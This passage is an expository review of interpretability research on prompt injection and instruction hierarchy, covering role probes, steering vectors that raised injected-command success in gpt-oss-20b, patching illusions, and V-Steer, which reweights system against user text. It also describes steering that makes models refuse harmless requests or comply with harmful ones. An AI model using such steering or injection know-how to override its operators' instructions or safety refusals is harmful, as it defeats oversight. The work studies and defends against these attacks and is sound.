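The size of a component doesn't determine its influence. Because about 95% of the difference between the two versions lies outside the role dimensions, Mogford suspects that role doesn't affect the outcome. But if later layers use only the remaining 5%, that part would determine the outcome.

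### The authors' reply

charlescye treats the probe directions as measurements of perceived role, not as the cause of behaviour, and replied that the team's own early steering results had looked good but were not robust.

On this view, steering along a probe direction can't refute the original claim that perceived role causes compliance, because the probe may measure perceived role without controlling it, as a thermometer measures a fever. Evidence for the claim would then have to come from changing perceived role in some other way. As such evidence, charlescye cites the fixed-command experiment, in which compliance rose with Userness.

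Two things can be correlated because one causes the other or because something else causes both. The probe measures Userness in the command before the model responds, so compliance can't have caused Userness. A common cause, charlescye argues, would have to vary with the real role tags, respond to false claims about the source, and affect compliance. Anything that did all this would be perceived role or a part of it.

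### Framing as an instrumental variable

charlescye compares this design to an instrumental variable, a method that economists use when they can't control a suspected cause directly. They look for something else that changes the cause and has no other way of affecting the outcome.

Suppose a town uses a lottery to invite some of its unemployed residents to a training course. Of those invited, 60% attend, compared with 20% of the others. A year later, the invited group earns $400 a month more on average. The method divides the difference in the outcome by the difference in the suspected cause:

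effect of attending = $400 / (0.60 − 0.20) = $1,000 a month.

This is the average effect for people who attended because of the invitation, assuming the invitation discouraged no one from attending. Comparing everyone who attended with everyone who didn't would be less reliable, because people who choose to attend may already be more motivated.

The calculation requires that the invitation changes attendance, is unrelated to people's other characteristics, and affects earnings only through attendance. If the letter also included a list of job vacancies, the list would raise some people's earnings even if they didn't take the course, and the $1,000 estimate would be wrong.

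In the role experiment, the text around the command corresponds to the invitation, perceived role corresponds to attendance, and compliance corresponds to earnings. The first two requirements hold fairly well. Of the 212 framings, 24% attribute the command to the user, and these make up all of the top 5% by Userness. Ye and colleagues also drew the framing and web page for each attempt at random.

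The third requirement is the weak point. A framing could affect compliance without changing which speaker the model represents, for example by making the command look like a new request instead of quoted material, or by making it stand out from the rest of the page. The framing itself can then be the common cause, if it raises Userness in one way and compliance in another, whereas charlescye's argument requires the common cause to be something inside the model that resembles role.

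One could answer that looking like a new request is part of perceived role. But if "role" covers everything that makes text seem like an instruction to carry out, the assumption is almost true by definition. The conclusion is also weaker, because it no longer means that the model mistakes a web page for the user.

Ye and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for the source each framing claims, and it gives some evidence about this. The claimed source still predicts compliance when Userness is the same. The table gives the compliance rates the regression predicts for a command with 30% Userness.

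| Source claimed by the framing | Predicted compliance |
|---|---|
| User | 62% |
| Assistant | 41% |
| Tool | 27% |

If framing affected compliance only through Userness, these three figures would be equal. The differences from the assistant framing have p-values of 0.025 and 0.043, so the evidence is moderate. This result doesn't refute the assumption, because the assumption is about perceived role, and Userness is only a noisy measure of that. If the probe misses part of the perceived role, the claimed source could predict compliance because it correlates with that part.

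Comparing individual framings would be a better test. Suppose two framings both raise Userness by 20 points, but one raises compliance by 30 points and the other by 5. Compliance would then rise by 1.5 points per point of Userness for the first framing and 0.25 for the second. Differences this large across many framings, beyond what chance and the curved relation between Userness and compliance would produce, would suggest that some framings affect compliance other than through Userness. The 30 of the 212 framings that make no claim about the source would be especially useful for this test.

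### Steering with a user-minus-tool vector

Participants in a July 2026 training programme tested the claim by steering gpt-oss-20b in a different way. They placed the same injected command in two versions of a web page, one attributing it to the user and the other to a tool. At layer 11, they averaged the activations over the command's tokens in each version and subtracted the tool average from the user average.

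Adding the user-minus-tool vector to the command in the tool version raised the success rate steadily, from nearly 0 to nearly 80%, and raised it more than random vectors did. Subtracting the vector in the user version lowered the success rate to nearly 0. Each strength had 50 runs, with 20 for the random-vector comparison.

The samples are small but large enough to show this difference. If 40 of 50 attempts succeed, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If none of 20 succeeds, the true rate is probably no higher than 17%.

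The rise is more informative than the fall, because a damaged model would rarely complete the several steps needed for success. The result also shows that steering can change compliance in gpt-oss-20b, which Mogford's control failed to show. It doesn't answer Mogford's question, though, because Mogford tested text written in the style of the model's reasoning, while the new experiment tested commands attributed to a user.

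The participants argue that Mogford's probe vector failed because probe directions are built to predict, not to change behaviour. That is plausible, since accurate probes often steer poorly. But the tests also differ in task, layer and steering strength, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

The new vector may not isolate perceived role. It contains everything the two framings changed, on average, in the command's activations. This may include whether the command seems to begin a new message, whether it seems to be quoted, and what kind of text the model predicts next. If the user framing makes the model comply for any of these reasons, adding the vector should reproduce at least part of the effect. The vector therefore has the same weakness as the instrumental-variable argument.

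The experiment adds to that argument by showing that whatever determines compliance can act through the command's own tokens. A framing could also work directly, if attention heads at later tokens attend to the framing's words. But here the framing still attributed the command to a tool, and changing only the command's activations was enough to make the model comply.

After steering, the probe at layer 14 also gave the command a much higher Userness. The vector comes from two framings that already differed in Userness, so this increase isn't separate evidence that the vector isolates role. The participants say they expected this reading only three layers later.

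A vector built from neutral text would come closer to isolating role. Researchers could take the passages Ye and colleagues used to train their probes, subtract the average activation inside tool tags from the average inside user tags, and add the difference to the activations of the injected command. If this also raised compliance, the wording of the framings could not explain the increase, although the vector could still include other features associated with user tags.

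Researchers could also split the existing vector into the part inside the role probes' dimensions and the rest, then steer with each part separately at its original size. If only the part inside those dimensions changed compliance, that would support the role explanation. If only the rest did, the probes would be missing what drives compliance, whether or not that counts as role. The difference vector between two framings that both attribute the command to a tool but differ in format would be a better control for specificity than a random vector.

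None of this would show that the vector carries the effect in ordinary runs. The participants scaled the vector relative to the length of the activations, and a push of less than half that length brought Userness close to 100%. The framing itself may change the activations much less. The participants could test whether the vector explains the framing's effect by swapping projections of normal size between the two versions.

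### The subspace patching illusion

Even a normal-sized swap of activations along a direction can change a model's answer in the expected way when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion.

Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

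h = (x, 0, x), and output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could change the output, but it is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

Take a run with x = 1 and a donor run with x = 5, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This equals the donor's output, although the patch didn't change the third unit. The difference between the runs along this direction comes from the first unit, and the patch moved part of it into the second unit, which is normally 0.

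Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, and then John gives something to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". They used optimisation to find directions that seemed to encode the order of the two names. To check each direction, they removed the part that later weights map to zero and patched along the rest. If the effect mostly disappeared, they took this as a sign of the illusion.

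The table shows how much each patch reduced the average gap between the two names' scores. At 100%, the gap is zero, and above 100%, the model gives the wrong name the higher score on average.

| Patch | Reduction in the score gap | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
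| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect on the scores, but patching the whole layer had almost none. This could happen if two parts of the layer had opposite effects that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues doubt that this is common. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. This matters because most steering on conflict trials uses the residual stream.

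*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objected that good directions can also fail the check. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out exactly the unit that carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues kept only the readable part of this direction, the patch moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on how one scales the vector. Wu and colleagues left the readable part shorter than length 1. Scaling it back to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. But the readable part of the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, points the same way, so it also gives 5. Their broader point therefore holds in this example, because the good direction and the misleading one would both pass the check.

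Wu and colleagues also objected that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the score gap is a better measure, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. This is a fair defence of the measure, but the example is still weak evidence that the illusion would produce a convincing change in behaviour.

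### How common is the problem?

Interventions can produce activations a model wouldn't normally have. Suppose normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with several common methods, including ones that add a difference of means.

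A shift like this is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. An unusual pathway may be acceptable if a researcher claims only that a vector can control behaviour, but not if the claim is about how the model normally works.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to measure how often interventions succeed through them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they could switch them off and see which interventions had relied on them.

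When methods searched for a direction that changes the answer, they often found the planted pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81 to 100% of their successes relied mainly on pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Checking how close an activation was to normal ones didn't help, because on this task successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were.

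Liu and Chen's test limits every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. For interventions that added a difference of means, at most 0.2% did.

There was one worrying exception, in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal and searched for another that still changed the answer. In one version of this search, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task depended on neurons outside their normal range.

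The low figures are reassuring for difference-of-means vectors, such as the user-minus-tool vector, but a positive control showed that the test can miss unusual pathways. It detected 80 to 94% of the successes that came through planted pathways when these pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, it detected at most 2.6%. The tasks were also simple ones about grammar, pronouns and names. In a small check on an instruction-tuned model, Liu and Chen found one suspicious case among 599 successes, but they used plain text without role tags.

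## What separates a location from an explanation?

Suppose an intervention passed all of these checks, so that swapping ordinary projections along one direction at layer 12 changed which instruction the model followed, and no unusual pathway was responsible. Researchers would then know one place where the model carries information that affects the outcome, but not how the model computes or uses that information.

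Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that instruction hierarchy is "an internal arbitration process". Arbitration implies that some part of the model compares the two instructions and picks one. Their probes predict the outcome and their steering vector changes it, but neither identifies a part that makes this choice.

### What an explanation has to supply

A mechanistic explanation specifies which components are involved, such as particular attention heads or MLP blocks, what each one computes and from which inputs, and how their outputs combine into the response. It also has to predict what the model will do in cases that weren't used to build it, because a long enough list of components can be made to fit any result afterwards.

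A complete explanation of authority might go as follows. Heads in early layers copy the role from each role tag to the words of the instruction that follows it. At the user's instruction, other heads attend to the system's instruction and write a signal that the two conflict. At the last prompt token, some component combines this signal with the sources of the two instructions and selects the system's instruction. Late layers then raise the score of a token that fits the format this instruction requires, such as an opening bracket.

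This account is hypothetical, but each link in it suggests an experiment:

| Link | Intervention | What the account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Role tag to source | Stop the instruction's words from attending to their role tag | Probes can no longer read the true source from those words |
| Source to choice | Swap the source representations of the two instructions, leaving words and order alone | The other instruction wins |
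| Conflict to choice | Remove the conflict signal | The system loses its priority in conflict trials, while responses to compatible prompts stay the same |
| Choice to answer format | Patch in the choice from a run that the other source won | The response obeys the other source, whichever format it demands |

A real model might skip some of these steps. Suppose each instruction adds to the score of the format it specifies, and text after a system tag adds twice as much as the same text after a user tag. The system instruction would usually win, even though no part of the model had detected a conflict or chosen between the instructions. A probe could still predict the winner from the strength of the two contributions, and a steering vector could still change it by strengthening one of them.

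The two accounts lead to different predictions for new cases. If the scores add up, a user can override the system prompt by repeating a demand often enough. If the model selects an instruction by its source, repetition shouldn't help unless it also changes how the model represents the source.

*Instruction Anchor* (2026) comes closer to explaining which components resolve conflicts between different kinds of input. It finds that early attention layers pass on information from the competing inputs, that deep attention layers determine which one the model follows, and that a small set of heads is responsible for most of that selection. Intervening on those heads changes which input the model follows. But these prompts specify which kind of input to use, so the model doesn't have to infer authority from a role tag.

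### Splitting a score into contributions

Logit attribution is one way to look for the components in such an account. Since the final activation is the sum of everything the layers wrote, a token's score is a sum too, and each attention head's part of it splits further by the token the head read from. Leaving aside the rescaling step, one head's contribution from one earlier token t is

contribution = aₜ × (r · Wvₜ),

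where aₜ is the share of attention that the last prompt token gives to t, vₜ is the value vector (what the head takes from t), W is the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream, and r is the vector of the next token whose score we want to explain.

Suppose each instruction in the photosynthesis conflict is a single token, and one head gives 0.2 of its attention to the system's instruction and 0.5 to the user's. Before weighting by attention, the head's output is (4, 1) for the system's instruction and (0.2, 3) for the user's. Suppose also that the opening bracket of a JSON answer has the vector (1, 0) and the first word of a prose answer has (0, 1).

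| Text the head reads | Contribution to the bracket | Contribution to the prose word |
|---|---|---|
| System's instruction | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| User's instruction | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.7 |

If this were the only head that mattered, the model would write prose, mainly because of the user's text.

Zeng applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, he took the token with the highest score and added up the contributions to it over all heads and layers, separately for the higher-ranked constraint (C₁) and the lower-ranked one (C₂). The share of the higher-ranked constraint is then

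S₁ = C₁ / (C₁ + C₂),

and S₂ is the rest. In the example, the system's share is 0.2 / 1.7, or about 0.12. Shares can be negative, and Zeng counts a conflict as detected when the two have opposite signs, because one text then raises the score of the chosen token while the other lowers it.

| Prompts | S₁ at least as large as S₂ | Opposite signs | S₁ positive, S₂ negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against user | 6.52% | 25.61% | 10.92% |
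| Majority against minority | 71.01% | 16.42% | 71.74% |

By this measure, system text contributed at least as much as user text in only 6.52% of system-user prompts, while the majority's text did so in 71.01% of consensus prompts. Zeng concludes that the model detects system-user conflicts more often than social ones but consistently resolves only the social ones.

The last column can't be a share of all prompts, although the table's caption describes it that way. Every prompt it counts has opposite signs and so also belongs in the first column. As a share of all prompts, the last column could therefore be at most 16.42% for consensus and 6.52% for system-user, and both reported figures are higher.

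Both figures make sense if they are shares of the prompts with opposite signs. The higher-ranked text would then win against opposition in about 2.8% of all system-user prompts and 11.8% of all consensus prompts. On this reading, the majority's text has the larger share in 71.7% of consensus prompts with opposite signs and 70.9% of the others, so opposition makes almost no difference there. The 71.7% is also much too low to support Zeng's statement that the favoured side wins reliably whenever the model detects a conflict.

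Zeng's measure detects a conflict only when the two instructions' effects on the chosen token's score have opposite signs, so it can miss a disagreement. In the worked example, both instructions raise the score of the prose word, and the measure finds no conflict, even though the system's text favours the bracket by 0.6 and the user's text favours prose by 1.4. Attributing the difference between the two tokens' scores would reveal the disagreement. It would also help when the first word fits either instruction, because the chosen token's score is then little evidence of which instruction is prevailing.

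When the total contribution is negative, the larger share can go to the text that opposes the chosen token. If the system's text contributes 1 to the token and the user's text contributes −3, the total is −2, so the system's share is −0.5 and the user's is 1.5, although only the system's text supports the token. Zeng doesn't report how often the total is negative.

Even a well-behaved attribution covers only one step of the hypothetical account. It measures what heads write directly into the final score and omits what they pass to later heads and MLP blocks. It also attributes a head's output to the token the head reads from, even if that token got its information from elsewhere. For example, if the user's tokens carry a signal derived from the system message, the attribution assigns that signal to the user.

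### V-Steer

Zeng and colleagues turned logit attribution into a method of control called V-Steer. It works on the value vectors that a model stores, or caches, for every prompt token:

1. Mark the words of the privileged instruction and those of the conflicting one.
2. Run the model once over the prompt and take the next token with the highest score.
3. For each head, add up the contributions to this token from each marked stretch of text.
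4. Select the heads in which the lower-priority text contributes more, by at least a small margin.
5. In those heads, multiply the cached values of the privileged text by 3.5 and those of the conflicting text by 0.25.
6. Write the response from the edited cache.

The head in the worked example meets the selection rule because the user's text contributes 1.5 to the prose word and the system's text only 0.2. After the edit, the system's text contributes 2.8 to the bracket and 0.7 to the prose word, while the user's text contributes about 0.03 to the bracket and 0.38 to the prose word. The bracket now leads by 2.8 to 1.1, and the model writes JSON. The selection rule uses only the contributions to the prose word, but the edit works because the system's text also supported the bracket, and the edit increases that support too.

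On the simplest prompts from *Control Illusion*, the edit raised the system compliance rate from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that it must always follow the system's constraint raised its rate only to 10.8%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads edited | System compliance rate | Responses lost to repetition |
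|---|---|---|
| Selected by logit attribution | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| Only the heads not selected | 5.4% | 0.38% |
| Selected by a gradient method | 83.8% | 0.02% |

The gradient method estimates a head's total effect on the score, including its indirect effects through later layers. It does no better than logit attribution, which leaves out those indirect effects, so they don't seem to matter much for choosing heads here.

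Zeng and colleagues found that editing only the unselected heads had no useful effect, and they take this as confirmation that attribution finds the heads driving the conflict. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't hold the number of edited heads constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set of cached values, and V-Steer edits the shared set if it selects any of the four. If it selected 40% of heads independently, it would edit 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, of the sets. Editing a random 13% of the sets might have just as little effect as editing the 13% that remain.

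Rescaling the random half of the heads raised compliance by 52 points, about two thirds of the full effect. This is also hard to reconcile with a small, specialised circuit. Many heads seem to carry each instruction's influence.

Whichever set of heads is right, V-Steer relies on the operator to mark which text should win, because the algorithm has no way to determine this. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this on prompts with social cues, where they boosted the intern's constraint and suppressed the CEO's. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of following the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9%, and the same treatment cut its rate of following the majority from 44.3% to 13.0%. Since V-Steer strengthens whichever text someone marks, these results can't show how the model ranks unmarked text.

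They also built a version that finds the two conflicting passages automatically. It sorts the heads of one layer into two groups according to where they attend, and takes the passage each group concentrates on. Compliance was only 34.2%, compared with 82.9% for marking the whole system message and the whole user message. This version still uses the message each passage came from to determine which one to boost.

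V-Steer does not explain why the selected heads favour the user's text. They might respond to its role tag, its later position or its wording. Running the attribution with both constraints in the user message would show whether the same heads favour whichever comes second. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the heads form stable circuits for role priority.

Studies of training have the same limit. *HIPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make models follow system prompts better, and compares attention to the system prompt before and after training. It describes the attention pattern as a "mechanistic signature" rather than strict causal proof.

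### Tracing a steering vector through the model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, investigated what happens after someone adds a steering vector. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they studied refusal, where one vector can make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

They compared steered and unsteered runs over the same text. The two runs differ only from the steering layer onwards, so any difference in the next token must pass through the connections between later components. For each connection, Cheng and colleagues estimated how far its change moved the model from the unsteered token to the steered one, and averaged this over the whole response. They then kept only the most important connections, reset all the others to their unsteered values, and computed

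faithfulness = (m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

where m is the score of the steered token minus that of the unsteered token. If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with only the kept connections, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 0.85.

About 10% of the connections, or about 900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B, were enough to reach 0.85. The remaining 90% had almost no effect by themselves. The connections used by vectors from three different methods overlapped by about 90% or more, although the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. A set of connections found with one vector also worked for the others, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

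The most specific finding concerns attention. A head has to settle how much attention each earlier token gets, and what to copy from it. Cheng and colleagues froze each of these at its unsteered values in turn:

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention scores | 8.83% |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64.00% |
| The vector's own direct effect on what heads copy | 47.00% |
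| The vector's own direct effect on MLP blocks | 45.17% |

Refusal steering therefore mostly changes what information the attention heads copy, and hardly changes which tokens they attend to. It also acts through the MLP blocks, which Cheng and colleagues did not examine closely.

This is more than a location because it identifies what kind of change the vector makes and which routes carry it. It also correctly predicted that a set of connections found with one vector would work for another. But it explains only how steering changes refusal. The traced connections begin at the steering layer, so they can't show how the model computes the same signal from a harmful request without an added vector. Cheng and colleagues also steered each model at only one layer and warn that some findings may be unique to refusal.

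An equivalent analysis for authority would start with a vector that makes the model follow the system's instruction, whether that instruction is to write JSON or prose. Tracing the vector's effect separately in each case would help separate the choice of instruction from the format. Connections that matter in both cases could carry the choice, while those that matter in only one more likely carry the format. The next step would be to swap activations on the shared connections between ordinary runs where the model follows the system and ones where it follows the user. Finally, one would have to trace the signal backwards from the steering layer to the role tags.

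The finding about attention scores may not carry over to conflicts between instructions, because how much attention each instruction receives could be part of how a model settles the conflict. Zeng and colleagues show one failure in which attention in the later layers concentrates on the user's constraint.

### Does finding the place tell you where to intervene?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the plausible assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model produces it. They used facts such as "Paris is in France" in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

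They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts the answer, then restores the clean activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block. If knowing where a fact is located helps with editing it, edits should work best at the layers where restoring activations recovered the most probability.

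The tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods and measures, so a ceiling effect probably doesn't fully explain it. Tracing can also fail to predict where edits work because a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one supplied, so an edit can succeed without changing the place the fact came from.

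In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found the right place. They used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness. With ordinary steering vectors, editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit at each location, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the full model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

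An optimised edit is a form of training, so it can create a new route to the behaviour at a head that normally plays no part in it. Truthfulness could therefore still have a location. But the result does show that beating random heads with one kind of vector is weak evidence for a location, because the vector may suit the chosen heads better. The same caution applies to V-Steer's comparison with a random half.

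In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested whether locating a model's error makes it possible to correct the error by steering. They studied mathematical solutions that were correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. In five models, MLP blocks in the last quarter of the network fixed the model's choice of sign in most cases. Yet subtracting a direction for the sign corrected between 4% and 93% of held-out errors, depending on the model and task. In Llama-3.3-70B it corrected 13 of 14 errors on one task. In Phi-4, where the location was just as clear, it corrected almost none, because about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly and by a much larger margin.

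Layers at the same depth also did different things. Some in Qwen-2.5-72B pushed towards a minus whatever sign the model was writing, which Agarwal and colleagues call a stamp. One in Llama-3.3-70B was an amplifier that supported whichever sign the model was already writing. This distinction doesn't predict steerability by itself, since the late layer they classified in Phi-4 is an amplifier too. But it is the kind of information an explanation needs, and it carries over directly to instruction conflicts. A late layer that pushes towards prose could be a stamp for prose, an amplifier, or a component that supports the system's demand:

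| Trial | Stamp for prose | Amplifier | Supports the system's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| System demands prose, model writes prose | prose | prose | prose |
| System demands JSON, model writes prose | prose | prose | JSON |
| System demands prose, model writes JSON | prose | JSON | prose |

Researchers who attributed scores only on trials like the first row would find the same layer whichever of the three accounts was true. To learn what the layer computes, they would also need trials like those in the other rows.

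Some evidence suggests that knowing the mechanism improves editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing fails because it selects components by their effect on the output, and these are often the parts that extract and format an answer. They instead edited only the MLP layers that look up the fact. For facts about athletes, they identified these layers by where a probe's accuracy at predicting the athlete's sport rises steeply. These edits were more robust when they asked the question as multiple choice, and the models relearned the old fact more slowly.

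If authority works similarly, an edit to the representation of the source should still work when the JSON formatting, language or style changes, while an edit to late components should work only for the formats used to find them. This prediction is testable, and it is one reason to care which step in the process an intervention changes.

Later results don't settle the argument. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained AI agents on an overseer's corrections, once with changes confined to layers picked out by earlier experiments and once without that limit. On a Qwen model, the localised version used 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. It scored slightly worse on the remaining burden (0.225 against 0.205) but lost less of the model's existing abilities. Across five model families, no simple rule predicted when localised editing would work better.

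### The case for control without an explanation

A method can be useful even if its mechanism isn't known, and ROME is the clearest example. Its inventors used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues later showed that tracing doesn't predict where edits succeed, but that finding didn't make ROME any worse at rewriting facts.

V-Steer's reliance on labels also matters much less to a company than to a scientist. The company wrote the system prompt, so it already knows which text to mark. It can choose a setting by measuring how often the edit works and how much it harms the model's other abilities, without a theory of how the model treats authority. With whole messages marked, V-Steer's default strength lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6. Weaker suppression of the user's text brought the score back up to 64.2, with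 system compliance still at 60.6%.

A filter that reliably flags injections likely to succeed is useful even if it relies on their wording. Prediction can also be applied to interventions. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tests whether a model's internal signals can forecast which edits to a stored memory will work without side effects, and uses the forecast to choose the edit's strength or to skip the edit.

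Without an explanation, someone has to test every new model and setting, and the tests can mislead. When Zeng and colleagues increased V-Steer's strength far enough, attempts to hijack the model failed more often, but partly because the responses had stopped making sense. An operator who tuned the method on that score alone would have chosen a strength that broke the model. Phi-4 also shows the risk of moving a steering method to another model because the location looks the same. Understanding what the components compute could help people predict such failures before running the test, which is the best reason to keep looking for an explanation.
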